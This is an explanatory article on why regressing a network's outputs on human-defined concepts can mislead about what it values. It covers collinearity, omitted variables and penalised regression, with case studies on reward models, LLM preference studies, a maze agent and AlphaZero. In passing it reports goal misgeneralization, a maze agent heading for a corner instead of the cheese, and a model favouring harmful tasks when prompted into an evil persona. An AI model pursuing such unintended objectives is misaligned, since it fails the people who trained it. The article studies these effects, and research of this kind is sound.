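# When regressing a network's outputs on human concepts misleads about what it values

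## What does it mean to regress a network's output on human concepts?

A concept regression is a linear model that predicts a neural network's output from properties that people have defined and can score, such as the material balance in a chess position or the length of an answer. Researchers use it because a trained network contains no readable statement of what it favours, only millions or billions of unlabelled numbers that training has adjusted. The regression gives them a short list of concepts, each with a number called a weight. Reading the weights as the network's priorities, or even as its values, is sometimes roughly right, but it can also be badly wrong, even when the regression predicts the output very well.

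A concept here is a rule that turns an input into a number. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example, a rule that returns 1 if the player to move has both a light-squared and a dark-squared bishop, and 0 otherwise. Other rules are long pieces of code, like those in chess engines that score how freely the pieces can move. Helpfulness is also a concept if someone can score every answer for it.

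### The outputs

Game-playing networks have an especially convenient output for concept regression. AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, Go and shogi, has a part called the value head, which estimates how the game will end from any position as a single number between −1 and 1. A search procedure combines this estimate with a second output, a probability for each possible move, to decide what to play. A concept regression on the value head predicts its estimate from concepts such as piece counts.

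A reward model does a similar job for language models. People compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and training adjusts the network until the chosen answers tend to score above the rejected ones. In the usual design, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a small linear layer on top of a language model turns the model's internal state at the end of the answer into a single score. Training uses only the difference between two scores, so the zero point is arbitrary and adding 10 to every score changes no prediction. Developers then train another language model to write answers that score highly. For that reason *reward-lens* (2026), which introduces a software library for analysing reward models, describes them as defining what such a language model is optimising for.

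A chatbot has no value head and gives no score. What it can do is choose. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, showed language models two states of the world at a time and made them answer only "A" or "B". The options ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AIs gaining the legal right to own property. The researchers asked about each pair in both orders, since the order can sway the answer, and recorded how often each option won. From many such choices one can estimate a score for every option, its fitted utility, so that differences in score predict the choices. The standard formula, which reward models also use and which goes by the name Bradley–Terry, is

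P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(u(A) − u(B))))

where u(A) and u(B) are the two utilities. Equal utilities give a 50% chance, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Mazeika and colleagues used a close relative of this formula in which each option's utility has a spread as well as an average, so that the same gap predicts a less certain choice when the spread is wide.

Once every option has a utility, a researcher can regress the utilities on concepts, or they can skip the utilities and regress the choices directly. *Bouba Beats Kiki, and Other Regularities in the Subjective Preferences of LLMs* (Blumer, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) takes the direct approach with choices between two numbers, two baby names or two fictional cities, where no answer is correct. The researchers ran 20,000 comparisons for each kind of item and scored the items on concepts such as length, vowels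 and a name's popularity among babies born in 2020. In their regression, each concept multiplies an item's odds of being chosen by a fixed factor.

### Weights, standard units and R²

The plain form of the model is

predicted output = b + w₁ × (concept 1) + w₂ × (concept 2) + …

Fitting the regression means recording the network's output and the concept scores for a set of inputs, then choosing the constant b and the weights w that minimise the sum of squared errors. (Some researchers minimise the absolute errors instead, as McGrath and colleagues did for AlphaZero's evaluation.) A weight is then the predicted change in the output when its concept goes up by one unit and the other listed concepts stay fixed. Unlisted concepts are not held fixed. The prediction is calculated from the fitted equation, so the dataset need not contain two inputs that differ in one listed concept and match in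 all the others, and some datasets contain no such pair.

A weight per pawn and a weight per word are hard to compare, so researchers often standardize each concept by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation, a measure of typical spread. If answers average 300 words with a standard deviation of 100, a 400-word answer has a standardized length of 1. This makes the weights comparable, but it also makes them depend on the dataset. If researchers repeat the regression for the same network on answers that hardly differ in length, the standardized weight on length shrinks, even though the network hasn't changed.

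R² is the share of the variation in the output that the regression accounts for. It equals 1 minus the ratio of the sum of squared errors to the sum of squared differences between the output and its average. A model that always predicts the average has an R² of 0, and a perfect one has an R² of 1. Because R² is calculated for all the concepts together, it doesn't show how much of that share to credit to each concept.

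Neuroscientists fit the same kind of model to brain recordings. Ivanova, Schrimpf and colleagues (2022) explain in *Beyond linear regression* that if the features have plain names and the mapping is linear, each weight can be read as that feature's relative contribution. They caution that the weights become hard to interpret when the features correlate strongly with one another, or when the fitting method shrinks the weights to handle a large number of features. The list of nameable features also depends on the researchers' prior ideas, so it may leave out something important. *RewardExplainer* (2026) makes a similar point about reward models. Explanations built from a fixed list of attributes, such as correctness and clarity, can miss patterns in the model's scoring that aren't on the list.

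Psychologists have used the same method on human judges since the mid-twentieth century, as in Hoffman's study of clinical judgment. *Determinants of linear judgment* (Karelaia and Hogarth, 2007) gathers 78 such works from 1954 to 2006. In these works, researchers model a person's judgments as a linear function of cues and read each coefficient as the weight the person gives that cue.

### Linear probes

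A linear probe is also a linear model, but its inputs are the network's activations, the numbers that the network's internal units produce as it processes an example. The name goes back to Alain and Bengio (2017), whom *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) credits with an influential early example. The concept is usually what the probe predicts, rather than an input. For instance, McGrath and colleagues trained a probe to predict a board position's mobility score from the 16,384 activations at one layer of AlphaZero.

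The weights of such a probe attach to individual activations, so they don't rank material against king safety. The interesting number is the R² on positions not used to fit the probe. If it is high, the concept is linearly decodable from that layer, meaning that a weighted sum of activations recovers it. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recount how work of this kind, most of it between 2016 and 2019, catalogued a wide range of information present in activations, and they urge care in drawing conclusions from its presence.

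Probes can also predict preferences. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) had the open-weight model Gemma-3-27B choose between pairs of tasks, fitted a utility to each task, and trained a probe to predict the utilities from the model's activations. On tasks outside the training set, the predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87. The activations therefore contain information about which tasks the model picks. But the probe has no weights for concepts such as difficulty, topic or length, so a researcher who wanted to explain the model's choices would still have to supply the concepts.

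### An example with a known answer

Real networks come without an answer key, which makes it hard to tell when a regression has gone wrong. An invented one helps. Suppose a reward model scores 100 answers, and each answer has a length and a helpfulness rating, both in standard units. The score follows this rule:

score = 1 × length + 0 × helpfulness + unrelated variation

The unrelated variation has a standard deviation of 0.5 and represents everything else about an answer that affects the score. Helpfulness does not affect the score, but it has a correlation of 0.9 with length in these 100 answers. Most of the long answers are helpful and most of the short ones are not.

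So the true weights are 1 for length and 0 for helpfulness. A method for identifying what this reward model rewards should return those two numbers, or at least estimates whose margins of error include them.

### One weight, three claims

Suppose someone regresses a real reward model's scores on a list of concepts and finds a clearly positive weight on helpfulness. People use such a weight to support three claims, some much stronger than others.

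The most modest claim is only about association, that the output rises with the concept in these data. In the invented example, this is true of helpfulness when no other concept is considered, since the more helpful answers score higher because they are longer. To support such a claim, a researcher needs a sample that resembles the inputs of interest and is large enough to rule out chance, and concept scores that measure what they should. A claim about the weight must also include the words "with the other listed concepts held fixed", which the headline version usually drops.

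A causal claim goes further, because it means that the output would change if someone changed only the concept. In the invented example, this is false of helpfulness, since making an answer more helpful without changing its length does not change the score. The most direct evidence for a causal claim comes from making the change and observing the output. Without such an experiment, one needs a strong argument that the regression includes every relevant concept and combines them in the right way. McGrath and colleagues state that their methods measure correlation and do not establish causation. They also point out that some concepts cannot always be changed separately. In certain chess positions, for example, one cannot remove the option of capturing a queen without also putting a king in check.

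Blumer and colleagues ran the experiment with minimal pairs, items that differ in one concept and match as closely as possible in the others. They compared the language models' choices with what the regression had predicted from the original, uncontrolled comparisons. Predicted and actual win rates correlated at 0.94 for numbers and 0.88 for names, with average errors of 5 and 8 percentage points. This supports concept regression, at least for short items with a few dozen well-defined concepts. Simple win rates are a worse guide to cause. Across the five models in the study, multiples of ten won between 37% and 52% of their comparisons with other numbers, which looks like indifference or mild dislike. In the minimal pairs, being a multiple of ten raised the win rate by 31 to 35 points above an even chance, so treating the two figures as the same quantity would get the direction of the preference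 wrong.

*reward-lens* split a reward model's score into contributions from the network's internal components, then compared each contribution with the effect of intervening on that component. This decomposition is linear, like a concept regression, but its terms are components instead of concepts. In two reward models in practical use, the contributions did not predict the components' causal importance. *RewardExplainer* makes intervention part of its method. It accepts a feature as an explanation of a score only if adding the feature to an answer raises the score and removing it lowers the score.

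The most ambitious claim is that the system has learned the concept as an objective and pursues it across situations, including ones unlike those in the data. Showing that the concept has a causal effect on a reward model's score does not establish this, because a reward model only scores what it receives and doesn't pursue anything. If anything pursues helpfulness, it is the language model trained against those scores, which is a different network, and someone would have to show that training carried the preference over. Mazeika and colleagues similarly warn against confusing a reward model with a language model's own values, and they look for values in the language model's choices instead. In the largest models they tested, less than 1% of triples of options formed a cycle, in which the model preferred the first option to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. The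 researchers conclude from this and other signs of coherence that value systems have emerged in these models.

Coherence is some evidence that a system is pursuing something, since a system with no stable ranking of options could hardly be doing so. But a claim about pursuit also needs evidence from varied situations, especially those where the concept is separated from whatever usually accompanies it, and those where the system can act to bring the thing about and not only say which option it prefers. Even small changes in wording can matter. Blumer and colleagues gave each model the same pairs in 50 wordings, and in 12 of 14 combinations of model and item type, the wording shifted the choices by more than sampling noise would explain. Some of these shifts make sense. For example, when asked "which one would you put first?", Gemini 2.5 Flash overwhelmingly picked the name that comes first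 in the alphabet, which is a sensible reading of the question and not evidence that it values such names more. Other shifts had no obvious explanation.

Gilg and colleagues took the direction in activation space that their probe had found, added it at the words describing one task, and subtracted it at the words describing the other. Over the range they tested, the chance that Gemma chose the boosted task rose from about 1% to about 99%. This is strong causal evidence that an internal signal affects the model's choice between two tasks. However, the same probe's scores were lower for harmful tasks than for benign ones when the model played its default role of helpful assistant, and higher when a prompt gave it an evil character to play. A weight on harmlessness fitted to the assistant's choices would therefore have the wrong sign for the evil character, even though both run on the same network.

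## What happens to the weights when concepts rise and fall together?

In the invented example, if a researcher repeated the regression on both concepts with many samples of 100 answers, the weights would average out to their true values, 1 for length and 0 for helpfulness. But the researcher usually has only one sample, and the more strongly the concepts correlate, the further that sample's weights can be from the true values. Statisticians call this correlation collinearity.

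### Why the weights become unstable

The only answers that help to separate length from helpfulness are those in which the two disagree, such as long answers that aren't helpful. To see how much this matters, first predict helpfulness from length alone. In standard units the best linear prediction is r × length, where r is the correlation between the two. What this prediction misses is

leftover = helpfulness − r × length

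and it has a variance of 1 − r². At r = 0.9 that is 0.19, so only 19% of the variation in helpfulness is separate from length. At r = 0.99 it is 2%.

In a regression on both concepts, the weight on helpfulness depends on this leftover alone:

weight on helpfulness = average of (score × leftover) / (1 − r²)

The score in the example consists of length plus unrelated variation. Length drops out of the average, because the leftover is uncorrelated with length by construction. The unrelated variation would drop out too in an infinite sample, but in a finite one it lines up slightly with the leftover by chance. If σ is its standard deviation and n is the number of answers, the typical size of this chance average is σ√(1 − r²)/√n. Dividing by 1 − r² gives the standard error, the typical distance between an estimated weight and the true one:

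standard error = (σ/√n) × 1/√(1 − r²)

By symmetry, the weight on length has the same standard error. In the example, σ is 0.5 and n is 100, so the first factor is 0.05. The second factor is how much collinearity multiplies the standard error, and its square, 1/(1 − r²), is the variance inflation factor.

| Correlation of length and helpfulness | Variance inflation factor | Standard error of each weight | Range of the helpfulness weight in 95% of samples |
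|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.05 | −0.10 to 0.10 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 0.115 | −0.22 to 0.22 |
| 0.99 | 50 | 0.35 | −0.69 to 0.69 |

Even at a correlation of 0.9, the regression here easily separates a weight of 1 from a weight of 0. At 0.99 it often fails to do so, and in about 8% of samples it gives helpfulness a larger weight than length.

The errors in the two weights also nearly cancel. When the estimated weight on helpfulness is 0.35 too high, the weight on length is about 0.35 too low, so their sum stays close to 1, with a standard error of only 0.05. At r = 1 the two concepts have the same value for every answer, so the data determine only the sum of the weights. Weights of 1 and 0 fit exactly as well as 0 and 1, or 50 and −49.

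With more than two concepts, the R² from regressing one concept on all the others replaces r². Sharma, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive this general version in *The limits of interpretability in multiple linear regression* and cite a common rule of thumb that an inflation factor above 10 is severe. The general version matters because a concept can be redundant without closely matching any other single concept. In chess, total material is a weighted sum of the piece counts, so if a list contains the total and every count, their inflation factors are infinite, even if no two items on the list correlate very strongly.

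Lists of qualities for judging text often overlap too. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 attempts at consulting tasks on five criteria that were meant to be distinct. Two of them, data integrity and execution, correlated at 0.74, and the five probably reflect only two or three underlying qualities. That correlation alone gives an inflation factor of only 2.2, which a moderately larger sample would offset. A researcher should therefore calculate the factor before deciding whether the overlap is a problem.

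### Why prediction stays good

Suppose that r is 0.99 and that an unlucky sample gives weights of 0.65 for length and 0.35 for helpfulness, instead of the true weights of 1 and 0. The predictions then differ from those of the true rule by 0.35 × (helpfulness − length). Since the two concepts are nearly equal for almost every answer, their difference has a standard deviation of only 0.14, and the predictions shift by about 0.05, a tenth of the unrelated variation in the scores. On new answers of the same kind, the true weights have an R² of 0.800 and the unlucky ones have 0.798. Even weights of 0 and 1, which attribute the whole effect to helpfulness, have an R² of 0.784.

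Sharma and colleagues describe this in terms of directions in which the weights can move. Raising both weights together changes the predictions a lot, so the data tightly constrain their sum. Raising one and lowering the other hardly changes the predictions, so the data barely constrain their difference. They call directions that hardly change the predictions soft modes, after the motions of a physical system that take little energy. Soft modes are seldom a problem for people who only want predictions, as *Interpretability of linear regression models of glassy dynamics* (2025) points out, but they become a problem when someone interprets the weights.

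The difference in weights would also matter for unusual answers. If an answer is two standard deviations longer than average and two less helpful, the true rule gives it a score of 2, while weights of 0 on length and 1 on helpfulness give it −2. At r = 0.99 the sample contains practically no such answers, so they don't affect the R².

Measuring a concept's importance by how much R² rises when it enters the regression can also mislead, because the rise depends on the order in which concepts enter. At r = 0.9, length alone accounts for 0.8 of the variation in the scores, and helpfulness adds nothing. If helpfulness enters first, it accounts for 0.648 and length adds only 0.152. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) reports the R² of a harmfulness score on its own, then the gain from adding features of the text, such as hedging. With that order, variation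 that harmfulness shares with the text features counts towards harmfulness.

### Why a larger sample may not help

A larger sample cures the instability, because the standard error shrinks as the sample grows. Unlike a human judge, a network can score as many answers as a researcher can supply. Bringing the standard error back to 0.05 at r = 0.99 takes about 5,000 answers instead of 100, which is often feasible.

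More data does not always produce sensible weights when concepts rise and fall together. Sharma and colleagues fitted regressions to two physics datasets. In one, they predicted the temperature at which a material becomes superconducting from 81 features of its chemical composition. With ten data points per feature, many weights varied across repeated samples by as much as their own size. With 200 per feature, the spread shrank, and the R² on new materials was 0.735, almost the same as on the materials used for fitting. Yet the average and the geometric average of the atomic mass still had weights of opposite signs, even though they measure almost the same thing and correlate with the temperature in the same direction. A weighted average of the atomic radius had one of the largest weights, but its variance inflation factor was around 10,000, which means the other features predicted it almost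 perfectly.

The reason is visible in the formula for two concepts. If the output is also in standard units, and c₁ and c₂ are its simple correlations with the concepts, then

w₁ = (c₁ − r × c₂) / (1 − r²)

w₂ = (c₂ − r × c₁) / (1 − r²)

The second concept's weight is negative whenever c₂ is smaller than r × c₁. For example, if the two concepts have correlations of 0.6 and 0.5 with the output and r = 0.9 with each other, their weights are 0.79 and −0.21. More data would only make the estimates of these weights more precise.

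If the regression contains everything relevant and has the right form, the negative weight is correct. If not, dividing by 1 − r² magnifies small flaws. In the invented example at r = 0.99, if the variation called unrelated actually has a correlation of 0.05 with helpfulness and none with length, the weights in an infinite sample are about −0.24 for length and 1.26 for helpfulness, the reverse of the truth. Few researchers would notice so small a correlation.

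### Weight on a cue the judge never saw

Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, gives an early example of a misleading sign, involving human judges. In a textbook case with two cues, the judgment correlates 0.400 with the first cue and 0.000 with the second, and the cues correlate 0.707 with each other. The formula above gives weights of 0.800 and −0.566. Hoffman points out that the second weight would be −0.566 even if the judge had never had access to the second cue, because the calculation uses only the three correlations.

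Statisticians call the second cue a suppressor. The same three numbers can arise with a reward model. Suppose an answer's length reflects information and padding equally, information and padding are uncorrelated, and the reward model responds only to information. A researcher who has no measure of information regresses the score on length and padding. Length gets a positive weight, and padding gets −0.566 because subtracting it from length recovers the information. Including padding doubles R² from 0.16 to 0.32. But it would be wrong to conclude that the reward model penalises padding, because adding padding to an answer also makes it longer, and the two contributions cancel, leaving the score unchanged.

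Hoffman's case does need information from outside the regression, such as that in this illustration. If a judge used only the first cue, and the remaining variation in the judgments was unrelated to either cue, the second cue would have a correlation of 0.400 × 0.707 = 0.283 with the judgment and a weight of 0.

Hoffman's remedy was to multiply each weight by the concept's simple correlation with the judgment and divide by R². These relative weights add up to 1. In his case they are 1.000 and 0.000, which fits the fact that padding doesn't affect the reward model's score. But the correlations of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.9 used earlier give relative weights of about 1.29 and −0.29, and a negative share of the credit has no clear meaning. Relative weights are also calculated from the original weights, so they share the original weights' instability.

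### The maze agent

A 2023 study of a maze-running agent is a good test of these ideas because its researchers publicly answered the objection with new data. Langosco and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, had trained networks to steer a simulated mouse to a piece of cheese. While the agent used in the 2023 study was being trained, the cheese always lay in the 5×5 block of squares at the top right of the maze, so going to the cheese also meant going toward the top-right corner. When the cheese lay elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner.

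*Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (2023) examined which features of a maze predict that choice. It used only mazes with a fork where the paths to the cheese and the corner diverge. A regression on four distances predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 83.3% accuracy, compared with 69.1% for always guessing that it would. Three of the weights made sense. The mouse was less likely to get the cheese if the cheese was further from the fork, whether in steps or in a straight line, or further from the corner. But the fourth weight was positive, meaning that the mouse was more likely to get the cheese if the fork was further from the corner, although this distance had the opposite sign in a regression on its own. The researchers wrote that this confused them.

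Dan Braun, a commenter on the post, warned against interpreting the weights of correlated features, adding, "Even the sign may be misleading." He suggested plotting the correlations and checking how much the weights changed on a different dataset.

Peli Grietzer and Alex Turner (2023) took up the suggestion in *Behavioral statistics for a maze-solving agent*. They ran the agent in 10,000 mazes, of which 5,239 had a fork. Always guessing the more common outcome was right 71.4% of the time. Six of the 11 candidate variables beat this baseline when used alone, with accuracies from 73.2% to 77.5%, and all six had negative weights. The number of steps from fork to cheese and the straight-line distance between them were correlated at 0.886. These two variables had variance inflation factors of 4.64 and 4.66, which makes each standard error a little more than twice as large as it would be if the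 variable were uncorrelated with the others.

The researchers then combined the distances in several ways.

| Distance | Six distances | Three | Four | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese to corner, straight line | −2.522 | −1.405 | −2.181 | −2.652 |
| Cheese to fork, steps | −1.200 | −0.577 | −1.211 | −0.911 |
| Cheese to fork, straight line | −0.523 | −0.516 | −0.515 | −0.419 |
| Cheese to corner, steps | 1.142 | | 1.099 | 0.038 |
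| Cheese to 5×5 block, straight line | 0.282 | | | |
| Cheese to 5×5 block, steps | −0.003 | | | |
| Fork to 5×5 block, straight line | | | | 1.239 |
| Accuracy | 84.1% | 82.4% | 84.1% | 84.5% |

The number of steps from the cheese to the corner had a negative weight when it was the only distance in the regression, a large positive weight when three other distances were included, and almost no weight when a fifth was added. Adding the fifth distance also doubled the weight on the number of steps from the cheese to the fork. Someone who had seen only one of these regressions could have drawn a confident conclusion about what attracts the agent, but that conclusion would have depended on which distances the regression included.

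Grietzer and Turner kept the three distances whose signs did not flip, and gave several reasons for trusting them. The signs stayed the same when the researchers split the data in different ways. In regressions on 200 random subsets of the variables, the two distances between fork and cheese never changed sign, and the straight-line distance from cheese to corner did so only a few times, while other variables flipped much more often. The researchers also edited mazes by hand to lengthen the path from fork to cheese without changing any straight-line distance, which reliably made the agent less likely to head for the cheese.

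The edits are the best of this evidence, because a sign can stay stable without reflecting a real influence, as happened with the superconductors. The screening rule can also discard real influences, because it treats the sign from a single-variable regression as correct, and that sign may itself come from a correlation with something else. If the true weights in the invented example were 1 for length and −0.2 for helpfulness, with r = 0.9 between them, helpfulness would have a positive weight on its own and would correctly turn negative once length was added. Simple win rates were misleading in the same way about the multiples of ten in Blumer and colleagues' study.

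Something similar may explain the puzzling signs in the maze, for which Grietzer and Turner could find no intuitive mechanism. The environment generates its mazes with Kruskal's algorithm, which leaves no loops, so the path from the cheese to the corner must pass through the fork. The steps from cheese to corner therefore equal the steps from cheese to fork plus the steps from fork to corner. A positive weight on the total, together with a larger negative weight on the first part, amounts to a positive weight on the second part. This would explain why the total's weight collapsed when the researchers added a direct measure of the distance from fork to corner. A positive weight on that distance could make sense, since the corner may attract the mouse less when it is far away.

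The evidence was weakest for the study's most interesting variable, the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese. An agent that valued the cheese and the corner at fixed amounts, and discounted them by the time needed to reach them, would count steps and ignore straight-line distance. The original post therefore emphasized its finding that straight-line distance mattered even after accounting for steps. But dropping either fork-to-cheese distance, steps or straight-line, from the three-distance regression lowered accuracy by only about half a percentage point, while dropping both lowered it by five points. In a second batch of 10,000 runs, dropping the straight-line distance did not reduce accuracy. Hand edits that changed this distance were harder to make and gave mixed results. Grietzer and Turner were ultimately confident in the other two influences but only weakly favoured this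 one, and Turner said he would no longer make it a headline result.

### Many equally good models

In the maze study, a regression with four distances was as accurate as one with six. Statisticians call the existence of many different models with similar accuracy the Rashomon effect. *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful* (Fisher, Rudin and Dominici, 2018) defines a Rashomon set as every model of a given type whose expected error is within a chosen margin of a reference model's. The paper then measures how much each model in the set relies on a given variable, rather than choosing a single best model.

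A model's reliance on a variable is its error after the variable is scrambled, so that it carries no information about the output, divided by its error before. A ratio of 1 means no reliance, and a ratio of 2 means that the error doubles. The range from the lowest to the highest ratio in the Rashomon set is called model class reliance.

In the invented example at r = 0.99, suppose the researcher accepts any linear model whose squared error is within 8% of the minimum. The true weights of 1 and 0 qualify, and their reliance on helpfulness is 1, which means no reliance. Weights of 0 and 1 also qualify, and their reliance on helpfulness is about 8.3, which is very heavy. These data therefore don't settle how much the network relies on helpfulness. If the concepts were uncorrelated, every accepted model would have a reliance on helpfulness of exactly 1.

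Fisher and colleagues applied the method to COMPAS, a proprietary program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. They couldn't inspect the program, so they fitted models that predicted its scores from criminal records, age, race and sex, much as a concept regression predicts a network's output. They found that race, sex and unmeasured proxies for them were probably not the dominant factors in the scores. This conclusion assumes that at least one accurate model in the set relies on race and sex as much as COMPAS does. A concept regression needs a similar assumption about the network. The network computes its output in one way, and the models are the researcher's competing descriptions of that computation.

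In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked language models to choose the better of two answers and, separately, to compare the answers on 87 attributes. Many of these attributes overlap heavily, such as verbosity, elaboration and level of detail. For 19 of the models, the researchers regressed each model's overall choices on the attributes in two ways. One version used the model's own attribute comparisons, and the other used the majority opinion of all 19. The two versions predicted the choices about equally well, with 82.2% and 82.0% accuracy, but the average weight on harmfulness was −5.71 in the first and −2.54 in the second, on a scale where a typical attribute has a weight of size 1. Cao and colleagues name correlated attributes as one influence on the weights, but not the only one. The two versions also have different inputs, and individual models often did not consistently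 pick the same answer as more harmful.

The researchers also replaced every model's weights with those of a single model, Qwen3.5-27B. Accuracy on the data used for fitting fell only from 82.2% to 79.9%, so quite different priorities predict the choices almost as well. Still, sampling noise is a minor problem with about 50,000 pairs of answers, and the differences between models aren't just noise. The weights were highly reproducible when the researchers fitted them on separate halves of the data. In a simulation where all 19 models shared the same true weights, the fitted weights of different models had an average correlation of 0.944, compared with 0.609 for the real models. A stable difference between two models' weights is therefore good evidence that they choose differently, but much weaker evidence that harmfulness matters exactly 5.71 times as much as a typical attribute.

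The instability also affects methods other than linear regression. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) argues that when features are collinear, no ranking of their importance can be at once faithful to the model, stable across similar models, and complete, meaning that it gives every feature a definite place. One option is to give up completeness and report a tie when equally good models disagree about the order.

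### What ridge and lasso penalties cure

The usual treatment for collinearity is to penalise large weights. Ridge regression penalises the sum of the squared weights, and lasso penalises the sum of their absolute values. In both methods a number, often written α, sets the strength of the penalty.

Ridge regression is very good at removing instability. For standardized concepts, Sharma and colleagues show that it keeps a generalised version of the variance inflation factor below 1/(4α), however strong the collinearity. On their two main datasets, α = 0.1 gave good predictions and removed most of the erratic signs. But the same penalty has another effect, which the invented example at r = 0.99 shows.

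| Penalty α | Weight on length | Weight on helpfulness | R² on new answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.800 |
| 0.01 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.799 |
| 0.1 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.795 |

These are the average weights over many samples. The penalty barely changes the sum of the weights but shrinks the difference between them, so the weight is spread across two overlapping concepts. At α = 0.1, the standard error with 100 answers falls from 0.35 to about 0.04. The weight on helpfulness is now close to 0.43 in nearly every sample, although the true weight is 0. A researcher who checked whether the weights were stable would find that they were, and would be more confident in a wrong answer than without the penalty.

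Accuracy hardly changes between the rows, so choosing α by accuracy does not select the row with the right weights. Sharma and colleagues conclude that there is no fundamental reason to prefer one value of α for interpretation. As α grows very large, the weights become proportional to each concept's correlation with the output, and the regression no longer separates the concepts.

Lasso sets some weights to exactly zero, which leaves a short, readable list of concepts. When two concepts are nearly interchangeable, a strong lasso penalty keeps only the one that correlates more strongly with the output in the sample. If helpfulness and length correlate at r = 0.99, it keeps helpfulness in about 8% of samples, and the researcher would then report that the reward model rewards helpfulness and ignores length. A weaker penalty keeps more concepts and can leave the odd signs in place. The six-distance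 regression in the maze study used lasso, and two of its weights still flipped sign.

Sharma and colleagues suggest choosing a smaller set of features, for instance by removing those with very large inflation factors. This makes the remaining weights stable. But if the researcher removes length from the invented example, the weight on helpfulness rises to 0.9, because helpfulness now stands in for length.

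## What happens when an important concept is left out?

The weight of 0.9 follows from a short calculation. Suppose a reward model's scores follow the rule

score = a × helpfulness + b × length + unrelated variation

and a researcher regresses the scores on helpfulness alone. Since the two concepts correlate, part of the variation in length follows helpfulness:

length = d × helpfulness + leftover

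Here d is the slope, the average difference in length between answers one unit apart in helpfulness, and the leftover is uncorrelated with helpfulness. Putting the second equation into the first gives

score = (a + b × d) × helpfulness + b × leftover + unrelated variation

The last two terms are uncorrelated with helpfulness, so the regression gives helpfulness a weight of a + b × d. The true weight is a, so the error is b × d, the missing concept's weight times its slope on the listed one. Econometricians call this omitted-variable bias. Statisticians call the result Cochran's formula, according to *Interpretable sensitivity analysis for the Baron-Kenny approach to mediation with unmeasured confounding* (2022), which traces it to a 1938 paper.

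In the invented example, a is 0, b is 1 and d is 0.9, so the regression gives helpfulness a weight of 0.9 even though the reward model doesn't use it. The predictions have a variance of 0.81 and the scores a variance of 1.25, so R² is about 0.65, which many researchers would be pleased with.

Leaving out a concept causes no bias if the network does not use it (b = 0) or if it is uncorrelated with the listed concept (d = 0). Otherwise the bias can be positive or negative. If the reward model penalised length, with b = −1, helpfulness would get a weight of −0.9, and the researcher might conclude that the reward model penalises helpful answers. With several listed concepts, the same formula applies, but d becomes the slope with the other listed concepts held fixed.

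### Why more data does not help

A large enough sample removes the instability caused by collinearity, but it doesn't reduce omitted-variable bias. With 100 answers, the weight on helpfulness falls between 0.77 and 1.03 in 95% of samples. With 10,000 answers, the range narrows to between 0.887 and 0.913, but it is still centered on the same wrong value, 0.90.

The usual checks also fail to reveal the problem. R² stays at about 0.65 on new answers of the same kind. Plotting the regression's errors against helpfulness shows no trend, because fitting the regression removes any. *An Axiomatic Approach to Comparing Sensitivity Parameters* (2025) makes the general point that data alone cannot refute the assumption of zero omitted-variable bias.

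Repeating the regression on a second dataset with different correlations can indicate that a concept is missing. If the correlation between length and helpfulness is 0.9 in one set of answers and 0.3 in another, the weight on helpfulness falls from 0.9 to 0.3, although the reward model is the same. The change doesn't show which concept is missing, and an unchanged weight doesn't rule out a missing concept, because the slope d may happen to be the same in both datasets.

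### Why a longer list is not always better

The obvious remedy of adding every concept one can think of does not always work. In the invented example, adding length brings the weight on helpfulness back to 0, but in other cases an added concept moves a weight away from its true value.

The earlier padding example is one of them. A regression on padding alone correctly gives padding a weight of 0, because that reward model responds only to information. Adding length to the regression changes the weight to −0.566. The bias formula gives the same number, because information has a weight of 0.566 in the score and, with length held fixed, information falls by one unit for each additional unit of padding.

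Adding a concept can also make a weight less accurate, by removing one of two errors that had cancelled each other. Suppose a reward model adds 1 point per unit of length, subtracts 1 per unit of hedging and ignores helpfulness. Helpfulness has a correlation of 0.5 with both length and hedging, which are uncorrelated with each other. On its own, helpfulness gets a weight of 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, which is correct only because the two errors cancel. If the researcher adds length but not hedging, the weight on helpfulness becomes −0.67. With the same unrelated variation as before, R² rises from 0 to 0.59, so the fit improves greatly even though the weight gets worse. Researchers therefore need some prior idea of what influences what when they decide which concepts to include.

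In chess, some concepts are partly consequences of others. An extra queen, for example, gives a player many more possible moves. If the regression also includes mobility, the number of possible moves, then the weight on the queen is the value of having a queen without the extra moves it usually brings. That weight is meaningful, but it differs from what a chess player means by the value of a queen, which includes those moves.

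### AlphaZero's piece values

The study of AlphaZero by McGrath and colleagues, which appeared as a preprint in 2021 and as a journal article in 2022, contains two concept regressions that leave out different things. Both have the form

predicted evaluation = tanh(w · c + b)

where w · c is the sum of the concept scores, each multiplied by its weight, and b is a constant. The tanh function squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, and it is also the last step in AlphaZero's value head. It makes an extra pawn count for less when a player is already winning. If a pawn has a weight of 0.2 and a queen 1.8, for instance, the pawn raises the evaluation from 0 to 0.20 in a level position, but only from 0.95 to 0.96 for a player who is a queen ahead.

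The researchers fitted the weights on 100,000 positions from human games and kept another 30,000 for testing. They repeated this for versions of the network saved at different points in its training.

The first regression used only the differences between the two players' numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. The researchers left out positions where both players had the same number of each piece, and divided each weight by the pawn's. After about 128,000 of the million training steps, the ratios had settled close to the values beginners learn: 3 pawns for a knight or bishop, 5 for a rook and 9 for a queen. A post on the Alignment Forum, *asot natural abstractions and alphazero*, described this as "approximately recovering the chess 9-5-3-3-1 piece values!"

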